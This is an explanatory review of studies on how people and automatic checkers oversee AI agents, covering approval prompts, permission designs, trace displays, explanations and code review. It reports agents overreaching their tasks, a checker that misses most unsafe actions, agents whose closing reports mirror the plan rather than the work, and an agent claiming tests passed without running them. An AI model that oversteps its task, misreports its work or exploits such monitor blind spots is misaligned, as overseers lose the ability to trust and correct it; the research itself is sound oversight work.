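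| Test | Bad actions | Share missed | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11.0% | not given |
| Real overreach at Anthropic | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 other real actions |
| AmPermBench, actions the checker examined | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The checker stopped 30% of the unsafe AmPermBench actions it examined and 32% of the acceptable ones. Its d′ was about zero, so it separated the two about as well as chance. The 32% is somewhat inflated, because an agent's retry of a legitimate restart after a block counted as another false rejection. Even so, the checker performed very differently in Anthropic's own tests.

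In the branch tasks, the checker stopped only five of 22 unsafe deletions. It rarely objected when the agent deleted a single branch belonging to a colleague, but it scrutinised commands that deleted several branches from the shared server more closely. Ji and colleagues suspect that it judges by how broad a command is instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. The checker could hardly verify ownership, because Anthropic hides the outputs of the agent's tools from it, and ownership is often visible only in those outputs.

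Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is less common in ordinary work. They also ran each task once, with one model, on the version of the checker in use in April 2026. A language model judged the actions, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 sampled.

No people reviewed the AmPermBench actions, so it's unknown whether they would have done better. They might well have, because a user knows which jobs are theirs and what they meant by "stale", and neither fact is in the command. The 0.6 points that human review added in the tester experiment came from commands whose danger was plain from the text, so this knowledge gave reviewers no advantage there. Anthropic calls its checker "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully by hand.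 In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which assumes they are far more careful than the average tester.

### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to catching a flight and tidying up the travel plans. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with budgeting. Every request described the action in plain words and included the data, recipient or amount. Participants saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked for it.

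Participants worked under one of three permission designs:

- **Ask about everything** (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model chooses** (44 people): a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules** (35 people): the participant first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

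People who decided on everything blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% where the model chose what to ask and 40% where people had written their own rules. After adjustment, the own-rules group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group where the model chose what to ask, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

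Unlike Anthropic, Yan reports what happened to the acceptable actions. The people who decided on every action stopped 5.9% of the required ones by mistake. Combined with their 60% catch rate, this gives a d′ of about 1.8. In the model-chooses group, 3.1% of required actions did not go through.

The averages hide large differences between actions. The table gives the share of requests for each overreaching action that participants approved.

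| Overreaching action | Ask about everything | Model chooses | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
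| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

### Does it matter why the agent asked?

The three designs differ in their policy triggers. Yan's results don't support the idea that a selective trigger makes people more suspicious, even though a request then signals that something may be wrong.

Yan randomly assigned participants to review either every action or only those the model chose to ask about. Both groups saw all seven overreaching actions, so the comparison is fair. Approval of those actions was 5.8 percentage points higher in the group where the model chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It should have been lower, because Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and seven of their ten approval requests were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18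 in the other group. They also took longer, at about 12 seconds per approval request compared with eight, though their ten included the harder decisions.

In this group, the model flagged actions and the participants decided whether to block them. The model flagged every case of overreach, and the participants blocked 54% of those cases. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have caught all the overreach but also blocked three of the 11 required actions.

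The 66.8% approval rate under people's own rules, seemingly the most dramatic result, doesn't come from a clean randomized comparison, because participants in this group saw a request only if their rule for that category was "ask". Ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so they couldn't refuse the requests to read bank transactions or messages because they didn't see them. The people who did see them were presumably more willing to approve them. Those who had chosen "allow" didn't see these requests either, but there were fewer of them.

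Counting all 245 cases of overreach in the group, however they were settled, avoids the problem. Participants approved 133, their "allow" rules let through 15 more, and the other 97 were blocked. In total, 60.4% went ahead, still well above the 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups, so the selection of requests can't explain the whole gap.

A second problem is that 19 of the 35 participants in the own-rules group were not part of the original random assignment, because Yan extended recruitment at the end for that design alone. The 16 who were randomly assigned blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who decided on everything, with a 95% interval of 10 to 40. This sample is small, but the difference is in the same direction as for the full group.

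This design as a whole probably let more overreach through. It is much less certain that people became laxer *because* the requests came from their own rules, since the designs also differ in when people made decisions and how many they faced. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test that.

The experiment does show that people seldom used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no required action, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". This was reasonable, since they couldn't know what would come up that day, and "never" rules on other matters blocked 11 required actions across the group. But "ask" only postpones the decision until the action comes up, when people approve most of what they see.

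### Were the approved actions unwanted?

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, but a person might still welcome it. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to see as a failure of review. Once a user has read, understood and approved a request, the action has the user's permission.

Leaving out the airport call lowers approval to 32% among people who decided on everything, 40% where the model chose, and 61% where people set their own rules. The first group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. The designs stay in the same order, so the objection affects the size of the catch rates more than how the designs compare.

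There is some evidence that people also approved actions they didn't want. Before the task, Yan asked participants about short examples, such as an assistant that decides to read private messages without being asked. In the own-rules group, 56 requests matched an example to which the same person had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these requests (43%) within about ten minutes of giving that answer, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons when they saw the particular case, and the assistant was simulated, so it couldn't read anyone's real messages. Still, participants' stated preferences gave them little protection against approving unwanted actions.

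Participants did not notice a difference in protection. They reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably between the own-rules group and the others. A company that asks users whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about how much overreach those users let through.

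### What the request shows

Yan's participants read sentences like "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but most reviewers of agents in actual use see less helpful prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Previews of the changes are common for file edits but not for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found 31 in which prompts showed a command but not its effect. In one of its examples, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

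Plain wording may not be enough either. The third experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the request contained. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four versions of the request, each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

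| What the request showed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The above, plus the exact details of the tool call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, plus the user's instructions and a full log of events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

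In the invoice case, the reviewer learns from the statement of the combined effect that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the user's instructions.

With only 20 people per version, the table can't establish the effect of any single step. For the last step, the adjusted change in unsafe approvals could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of four. But the overall difference between the first and last versions is hard to attribute to chance. Part of it comes from people becoming stricter, since false rejections also rose. People also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8.

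The people who saw only a short description had the easiest text to read but caught the smallest share of unsafe requests. Like a colleague who picks up a request from a queue, they did not know what the user had forbidden. Seeing the exact payload seems to have helped, so a plain-language summary works better alongside the payload than in place of it. The experimenters added the user's instructions together with the log, so how much the instructions helped by themselves is unknown. Even with the log, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and they approved the same number with the rearranged version.

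### Why the catch rates differ so much

Professional testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while people with no software background caught 60% of much milder overreach when they decided on every action. Expertise can't explain why the testers did worse, and neither can fatigue during the session, because they caught only 17% even at the start.

Bad actions were far rarer for the testers, who met one in a whole session, than for Yan's participants, who met seven in 18. People miss targets more often when they are rare, and being professionals would not have protected the testers from this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to eliminate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that rarity makes people less inclined to report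 a target, so they report fewer of the real ones but also raise fewer false alarms.

Leniency alone could produce the whole gap, but only if the testers wrongly rejected about one ordinary prompt in 500, which Anthropic could check. That rate would give a catch rate of 13.6% if the testers were as good as Yan's participants at telling bad actions from good ones (a d′ of 1.8) but more lenient. If they wrongly rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as real users do, then their d′ was less than half that of Yan's participants, and something besides the rarity of bad actions contributed to the gap.

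The wording of the requests is one possible explanation. Anyone who reads English can see that "Read your private messages" concerns privacy, but only someone who knows the syntax and takes the time can understand a shell command. None of the three experiments showed people the same action both as a raw command and in plain words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The difference may also come from what people were there to do. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant", and they had no other task. The volunteers who judged the invoice case were also there only to review. Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study, and each prompt held up their work. These results fit older research on automation, which found that people monitor less well when another task competes for their attention.

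Like the testers, a developer who approves an agent's commands in the middle of other work rarely sees a harmful request, usually has to judge a raw command, and has a job other than reviewing. But the developer knows the code and could lose it, which is the main reason to hope for a catch rate above 13.6%.

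## Experiments on checking an agent's steps and stated reasons

The volunteers who judged the invoice request caught more unsafe actions when they could also see a log of earlier events. A full trace contains much more than that log, but people can overlook an error in it, or find the agent's account so sensible that they stop looking for errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The agent's trace describes each action in text beside browser screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

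### The aquarium task

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. Of the twelve attempts that reached an answer, ten were wrong. Participants did better on the other tasks, with one wrong result in nine pizza orders and five in ten recipe searches.

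The sum itself is easy:

saving = 4 × cost of one visit − cost of the passes

Suppose, using invented prices, that an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's ticket costs $30, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost $300. One visit costs $110, so the family saves $140 with the passes. In six of the real attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. If it guessed $25 instead of $30, it would calculate a saving of $120.

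The aquarium's website also has a box for Washington state residents to tick, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. If residents paid $8 less per ticket, one visit would cost $86 and the saving would be $44. A summary such as "found the ticket prices, found the pass price, calculated the saving" would fit all three answers.

Only three of the six people whose agent had guessed the child's price noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Two participants noticed the assumption about residency, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Three people noticed that prices also varied by day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so stricter marking would have found more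 errors.

A trace can also be false. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and the second was a brief written account with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used all three displays to judge finished runs. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right one.

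| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong result often justified it by how the agent had approached the task. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could imagine doing the same. A flowchart makes this judgement easy because it shows which sites the agent visited and in what order. But a sensible order of steps is evidence of a good plan, and only weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. In the aquarium example, the answer can be $96 too high even when every step belongs in the plan.

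The process did help when a step was missing. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. For errors within a step, a list of assumptions should work better, since a resident can immediately correct "the visitors are not Washington residents". But people still went back to the original trace eight times with the list of assumptions, compared with four times with the flowchart.

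These results are suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong results correspond to nine, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so even the largest gap could be chance. The tasks paired with the flowchart may also have been harder. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, but a working product would have to generate them automatically, and an agent that never looked for residents' prices might well leave that assumption off its list.

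### A new interface, the same misses

For the third study, the researchers linked the list to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption brought up the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four runs with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the runs had produced wrong results.

Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results in each case, so the catch rate stayed at 54%. The whole gain came from two right results that they had rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new interface.

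On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average confidence in the wrong results they accepted rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 with the new interface. Their confidence in the right results they accepted fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7. A reviewer's doubts were a useful warning with the ordinary trace, because people felt less sure when they were accepting a mistake, but with the new interface they were about equally sure either way.

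Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may be to blame. They made the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The interface's one apparent benefit was speed, as people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The study had 12 participants, too few to settle any of these results. The 95% interval for the rise in misplaced confidence runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations, and the data are compatible with a sizeable improvement in accuracy. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Most people would not put that much effort into checking an everyday errand.

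### When seeing the steps helps

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 20 regular users of agents who judged finished office tasks. They judged correctly in seven of 23 sessions (30%) with only the chat and the agent's output, and in 15 of 23 (65%) when they also had a diagram of the steps. Unlike the flowchart in the Magentic-UI study, this diagram let people open each step, inspect its inputs and outputs, and run it again.

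The gain depended on the kind of error. In one task, the agent had swapped the destinations of news articles on the chosen topic and irrelevant ones. The diagram showed the swap, and correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. In another, the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a real one in Europe. Nothing in the diagram looked odd, and correct judgements rose only from two in six to three in six.

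Every run in the experiment contained an error, so the 65% is a catch rate, and the experiment could not measure how often people would wrongly reject a correct run. Part of the gain may therefore come from people being more suspicious rather than judging better. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) also reports that a redesigned trace helped 20 people locate errors in coding sessions.

People are good at finding errors in reasoning that is short enough to read in full. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in a model's written solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions, and asked 50 people to find them. When the model had reasoned step by step, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When it had first set out a plan and then carried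 it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

Even so, more people named the planned format as their favourite (26%) than the plain one (22%), so a company that chose a display by asking users would choose badly. Each of these figures is based on a few dozen judgements at most. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, while an agent's run can have dozens.

### Explanations raise agreement with right and wrong answers

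A reviewer short of time may read only the agent's explanation. The best evidence on the effect of this comes from research on question answering rather than agent actions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer.

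| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants so often agreed with wrong answers even when nothing supported them. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the levels. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones, so the share of correct final answers rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. This gain is not very reassuring for approval requests, where accepting one bad action can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

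Links to sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true in practice. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When people clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not click, but those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

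Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. So contradictions made some readers more wary, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

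Other studies mostly found similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted a model's answers more often when they saw an explanation written by AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased overreliance in decisions about tutoring, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed flawed steps still reported high trust in the model.

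Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard science and maths problems, with 25 people in each group. Those who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. According to the abstract, reasoning traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures show a rise only for correct answers.

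An explanation written afterwards to defend the answer did slightly worse, with people accepting 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. The difference on wrong answers is small enough to be due to chance. Participants rated this explanation helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time. This is another reason not to use people's ratings to judge how well they can spot errors.

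### Why Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its checker

Persuasive prose can be a problem for machine reviewers too. Anthropic's automatic checker is given only what the user wrote and the agent's actions. It did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and tool outputs.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "this target is definitely agent-owned". If true, this would make the action acceptable, but the checker would have no independent way to test it. Anthropic also suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge and leaves less room for the agent's framing. It removed the tool outputs mainly because web pages and files can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack whatever model reads them.

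The comparison is limited evidence about prose because the version Anthropic describes restored both the messages and the outputs, so either could have caused the drop in performance. Anthropic does not give the size of the drop, and its test set was small.

Removing this material also limited what the checker could detect. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The checker will also miss a harmful purpose revealed in the agent's reasoning if the action itself looks harmless. Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard.

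A human reviewer would also lose a guide to what to check. In the branch example, the sentence "these are 90 days old and already merged" could mislead a reviewer who takes it on trust, but a careful reviewer would know from it to look up the branches' age and whether they have been merged.

### Whether stated reasons reflect what drove the model

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a reason can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

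Many users assume that a model's explanations faithfully describe how it reached its answers. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them believed this was at least partly true of its explanations. Step-by-step solutions and links to sources encouraged this belief. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected it.

The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from experiments that plant a misleading cue in the question. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, reports that Turpin and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2023 and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Someone reading a model's explanation could not have told from it that the cue had influenced the answer.

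An agent's written reasoning can still affect what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took reasoning that an agent had written for one decision in a simple text-based world and inserted it into a different decision. The agent's action then tended to follow the inserted reasoning. But changes in what the agent appeared to believe about its surroundings did not consistently explain changes in which action it favoured.

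Wang's own experiment distinguished two ways in which reasons and actions can differ. Language models played poker and wrote down their estimates, the rule they were using and their decision. Their actions differed from what they had announced in only 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An automatic method that guessed the decision from free-form text had put Haiku's mismatch rate at 26%, mostly because it mistook options the model had mentioned and then rejected for its decision.

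The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to justify matching the bet. Its stated rule was to raise whenever its estimated chance exceeded the required chance by more than five percentage points, but it called the hand marginal and matched the bet. Haiku broke its own rule in this way in a third of its classifiable errors, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and when Haiku did so, it almost always chose the more cautious action.

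A reviewer who checked the arithmetic could catch such errors from the text alone. But Wang tests only whether the written parts agree with each other, so a model could pass perfectly even if its written reasons played no part in its choice.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), a small model gave the correct reason for intervening in 47% of cases after training, up from 38%. But measurements of the model's internal activity showed little sign of the stated reason before it began to write, which suggests that it put the reason together as it wrote.

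The accuracy of final reports matters in practice because many people read nothing else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about 9% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. More troublingly, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who approved the plan and later reads such a report will find that the two match.

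Some claims were unsupported. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had run none. The frequency of unsupported claims is unknown because the language model that checked the claims agreed with a human on only 56% of a sample, and usually erred in the agent's favour.

Whether a reason is true is a separate question from whether it is faithful, meaning that it actually led the agent to propose the action. If the three branches are merged and the user did mean remote ones, deleting them is fine whatever led the agent to propose it. The reviewer can check the first fact in the repository and the second against the user's instruction, without knowing how the model works internally. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the agent's reasons to predict what it will do next, for example before allowing it to delete branches without asking. An agent that says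 it deletes only merged branches may actually choose them by name, and a reviewer could not tell this from three correct deletions.

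## Experiments on supervising an agent through a whole task

Someone who supervises an agent through a whole task can run and test its work and ask questions, so they don't have to take its stated reasons on trust. But they have to decide when to do this and what to look for, often with no approval request to prompt them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 programmers supervised an agent through a whole task. Nearly all checked the agent's work in some way, but most of the time they still handed in faulty code without knowing it.

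### Six tasks, some with hidden defects

Each participant used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, such as billing members or building a waiting list. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before participants could hand in each task, but the researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

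In two of the tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In another two, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The remaining two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Six people resolved both of theirs, 16 resolved one and 14 resolved none. In four more cases, participants recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. A reviewer can deny an approval request without fixing the defect, so the closest figure to a catch rate includes these four cases, which makes it 32 of 71 (45%).

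| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill members | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 minutes |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 minutes |
| Build a waiting list | Kept the request listed first, not the one made earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 minutes |
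| Report the status of machines | Kept the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 minutes |
| Build class attendance lists | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 minutes |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 minutes |

The defect in the last row is a one-character error, `<=` instead of `<`. If one class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 in the same room, the faulty code joins them. Eleven of the 12 people who faced this defect handed in the wrong code, yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5.

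The share of people who resolved each defect varied so widely that the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. If people had resolved the class-merging defect as often as the billing one, the overall figure would have been 51%. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many faults a programmer would catch in ordinary work.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

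Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to lump together as "oversight":

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness after each task.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests.
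- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The distinction is useful because a company can easily measure the first two but usually can't measure the third, since nobody outside an experiment knows where the silent defects are. Whether oversight counts as effective also depends partly on the defect. The same amount of care would count as effective on the billing task but not on the class-merging one.

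Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had resolved the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to resolve it, and were on average only about 0.2 points more confident when they had succeeded. A model's confidence can also discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they resolved and 3.49 for the others. Of the 16 people who resolved only one of their two defects, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they resolved and one rated themselves less thorough on it. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not necessarily check more than people who didn't. Participants also gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a bug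 may have made them think they had been thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Differences between tasks don't support a simple link between time and success either, since the billing defect had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

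Participants spent much of the extra time without typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% on the others. A company that measured diligence by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake its best reviewers for idle ones. The researchers also used smart glasses to record eye movements and a watch to record heart and breathing measures, but neither device's data reliably predicted whether someone was about to miss a defect.

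### Python skill helped, experience with agents did not

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (8 of 14). There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend across all 36 people is just strong enough that it is unlikely to be chance. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which is a problem if agents let people produce code they could not have written themselves.

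People who often delegated long tasks to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Passi and Singh's conditions for meaningful review include knowing what the system can and cannot do. In this experiment, knowing the programming language seems to have mattered more than knowing agents, although a sample of 36 could easily hide a modest benefit from experience with agents. Regular users may also have learned a habit that didn't help here. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they seldom looked through an agent's work unless it wasn't working, which would usually miss defects that cause no visible failure.

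### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows how a person can check an agent's work and still learn nothing about its fault. The code had to combine a member's approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges into one total. Cancelled charges should have no effect, so the two versions of the calculation were:

correct total = approved charges − refunds

agent's total = approved charges

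A test can expose the defect only if these two formulas give different answers. As an example with invented amounts, suppose a participant has just seen the supplied checks pass.

1. They rerun the example that came with the task, or ask the agent to "check the code". This wouldn't necessarily reveal anything, because the example may not depend on how the code handles refunds and the agent may repeat its own mistake.
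2. They think about what could go wrong and test a cancellation. A member has an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30. The total should be $50 and the code returns $50. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it can't detect this defect.
3. They test a refund. The member has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50. The total should be zero, but the code returns $50.
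4. They have to realise that $50 is wrong. Someone who hasn't worked out the right answer beforehand may see a plausible number and carry on.
5. They have to correct the handling of refunds and run the test again.

A participant could also skip most of this by reading the code and noticing that it never subtracts anything.

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test code and recorded actions to trace all 71 cases through stages like these. The 43 unresolved defects break down as follows.

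| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not resolve it | 4 |

Few of these failures came from simple laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the required checks. The largest group checked without any particular fault in mind. In nine cases, the participant let the defect through even though the evidence was on the screen, so better tests alone would not have prevented every failure.

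Some participants handed part of the checking back to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which code tends to fail. Another had it write tests and then ran them. Using the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. Otherwise, a pass is just another green tick from the agent, much like the ticks in the Magentic-UI study. One participant instead noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalisation, wrote that test and saw it fail.

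A second researcher independently coded 24% of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it, so a few cases could belong in neighbouring rows. Moving them would make little difference to the gap between the 23 cases of general checking and the five of misread evidence.

### Learning that the agent had been wrong

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the next three, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%).

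They checked better in the second round but no more often, since over 90% had already done something extra in the first. The number who produced evidence of the defect rose from 15 to 20, and the number who recognised it for what it was rose from 11 to 19, so the number who misread the evidence fell from four to one.

All the participants saw their results, so there was no comparison group to separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant who had failed a task began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. That suspicion was reasonable in this experiment, because the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, but a developer whose agent is usually right would have less reason for it. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

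The visible failures offered another test of whether people become more careful once they have seen the agent go wrong. In the interviews, one person recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and described the discovery as having "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests that such a jolt may not last long:

- When the silent defect came in the very next task, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%).
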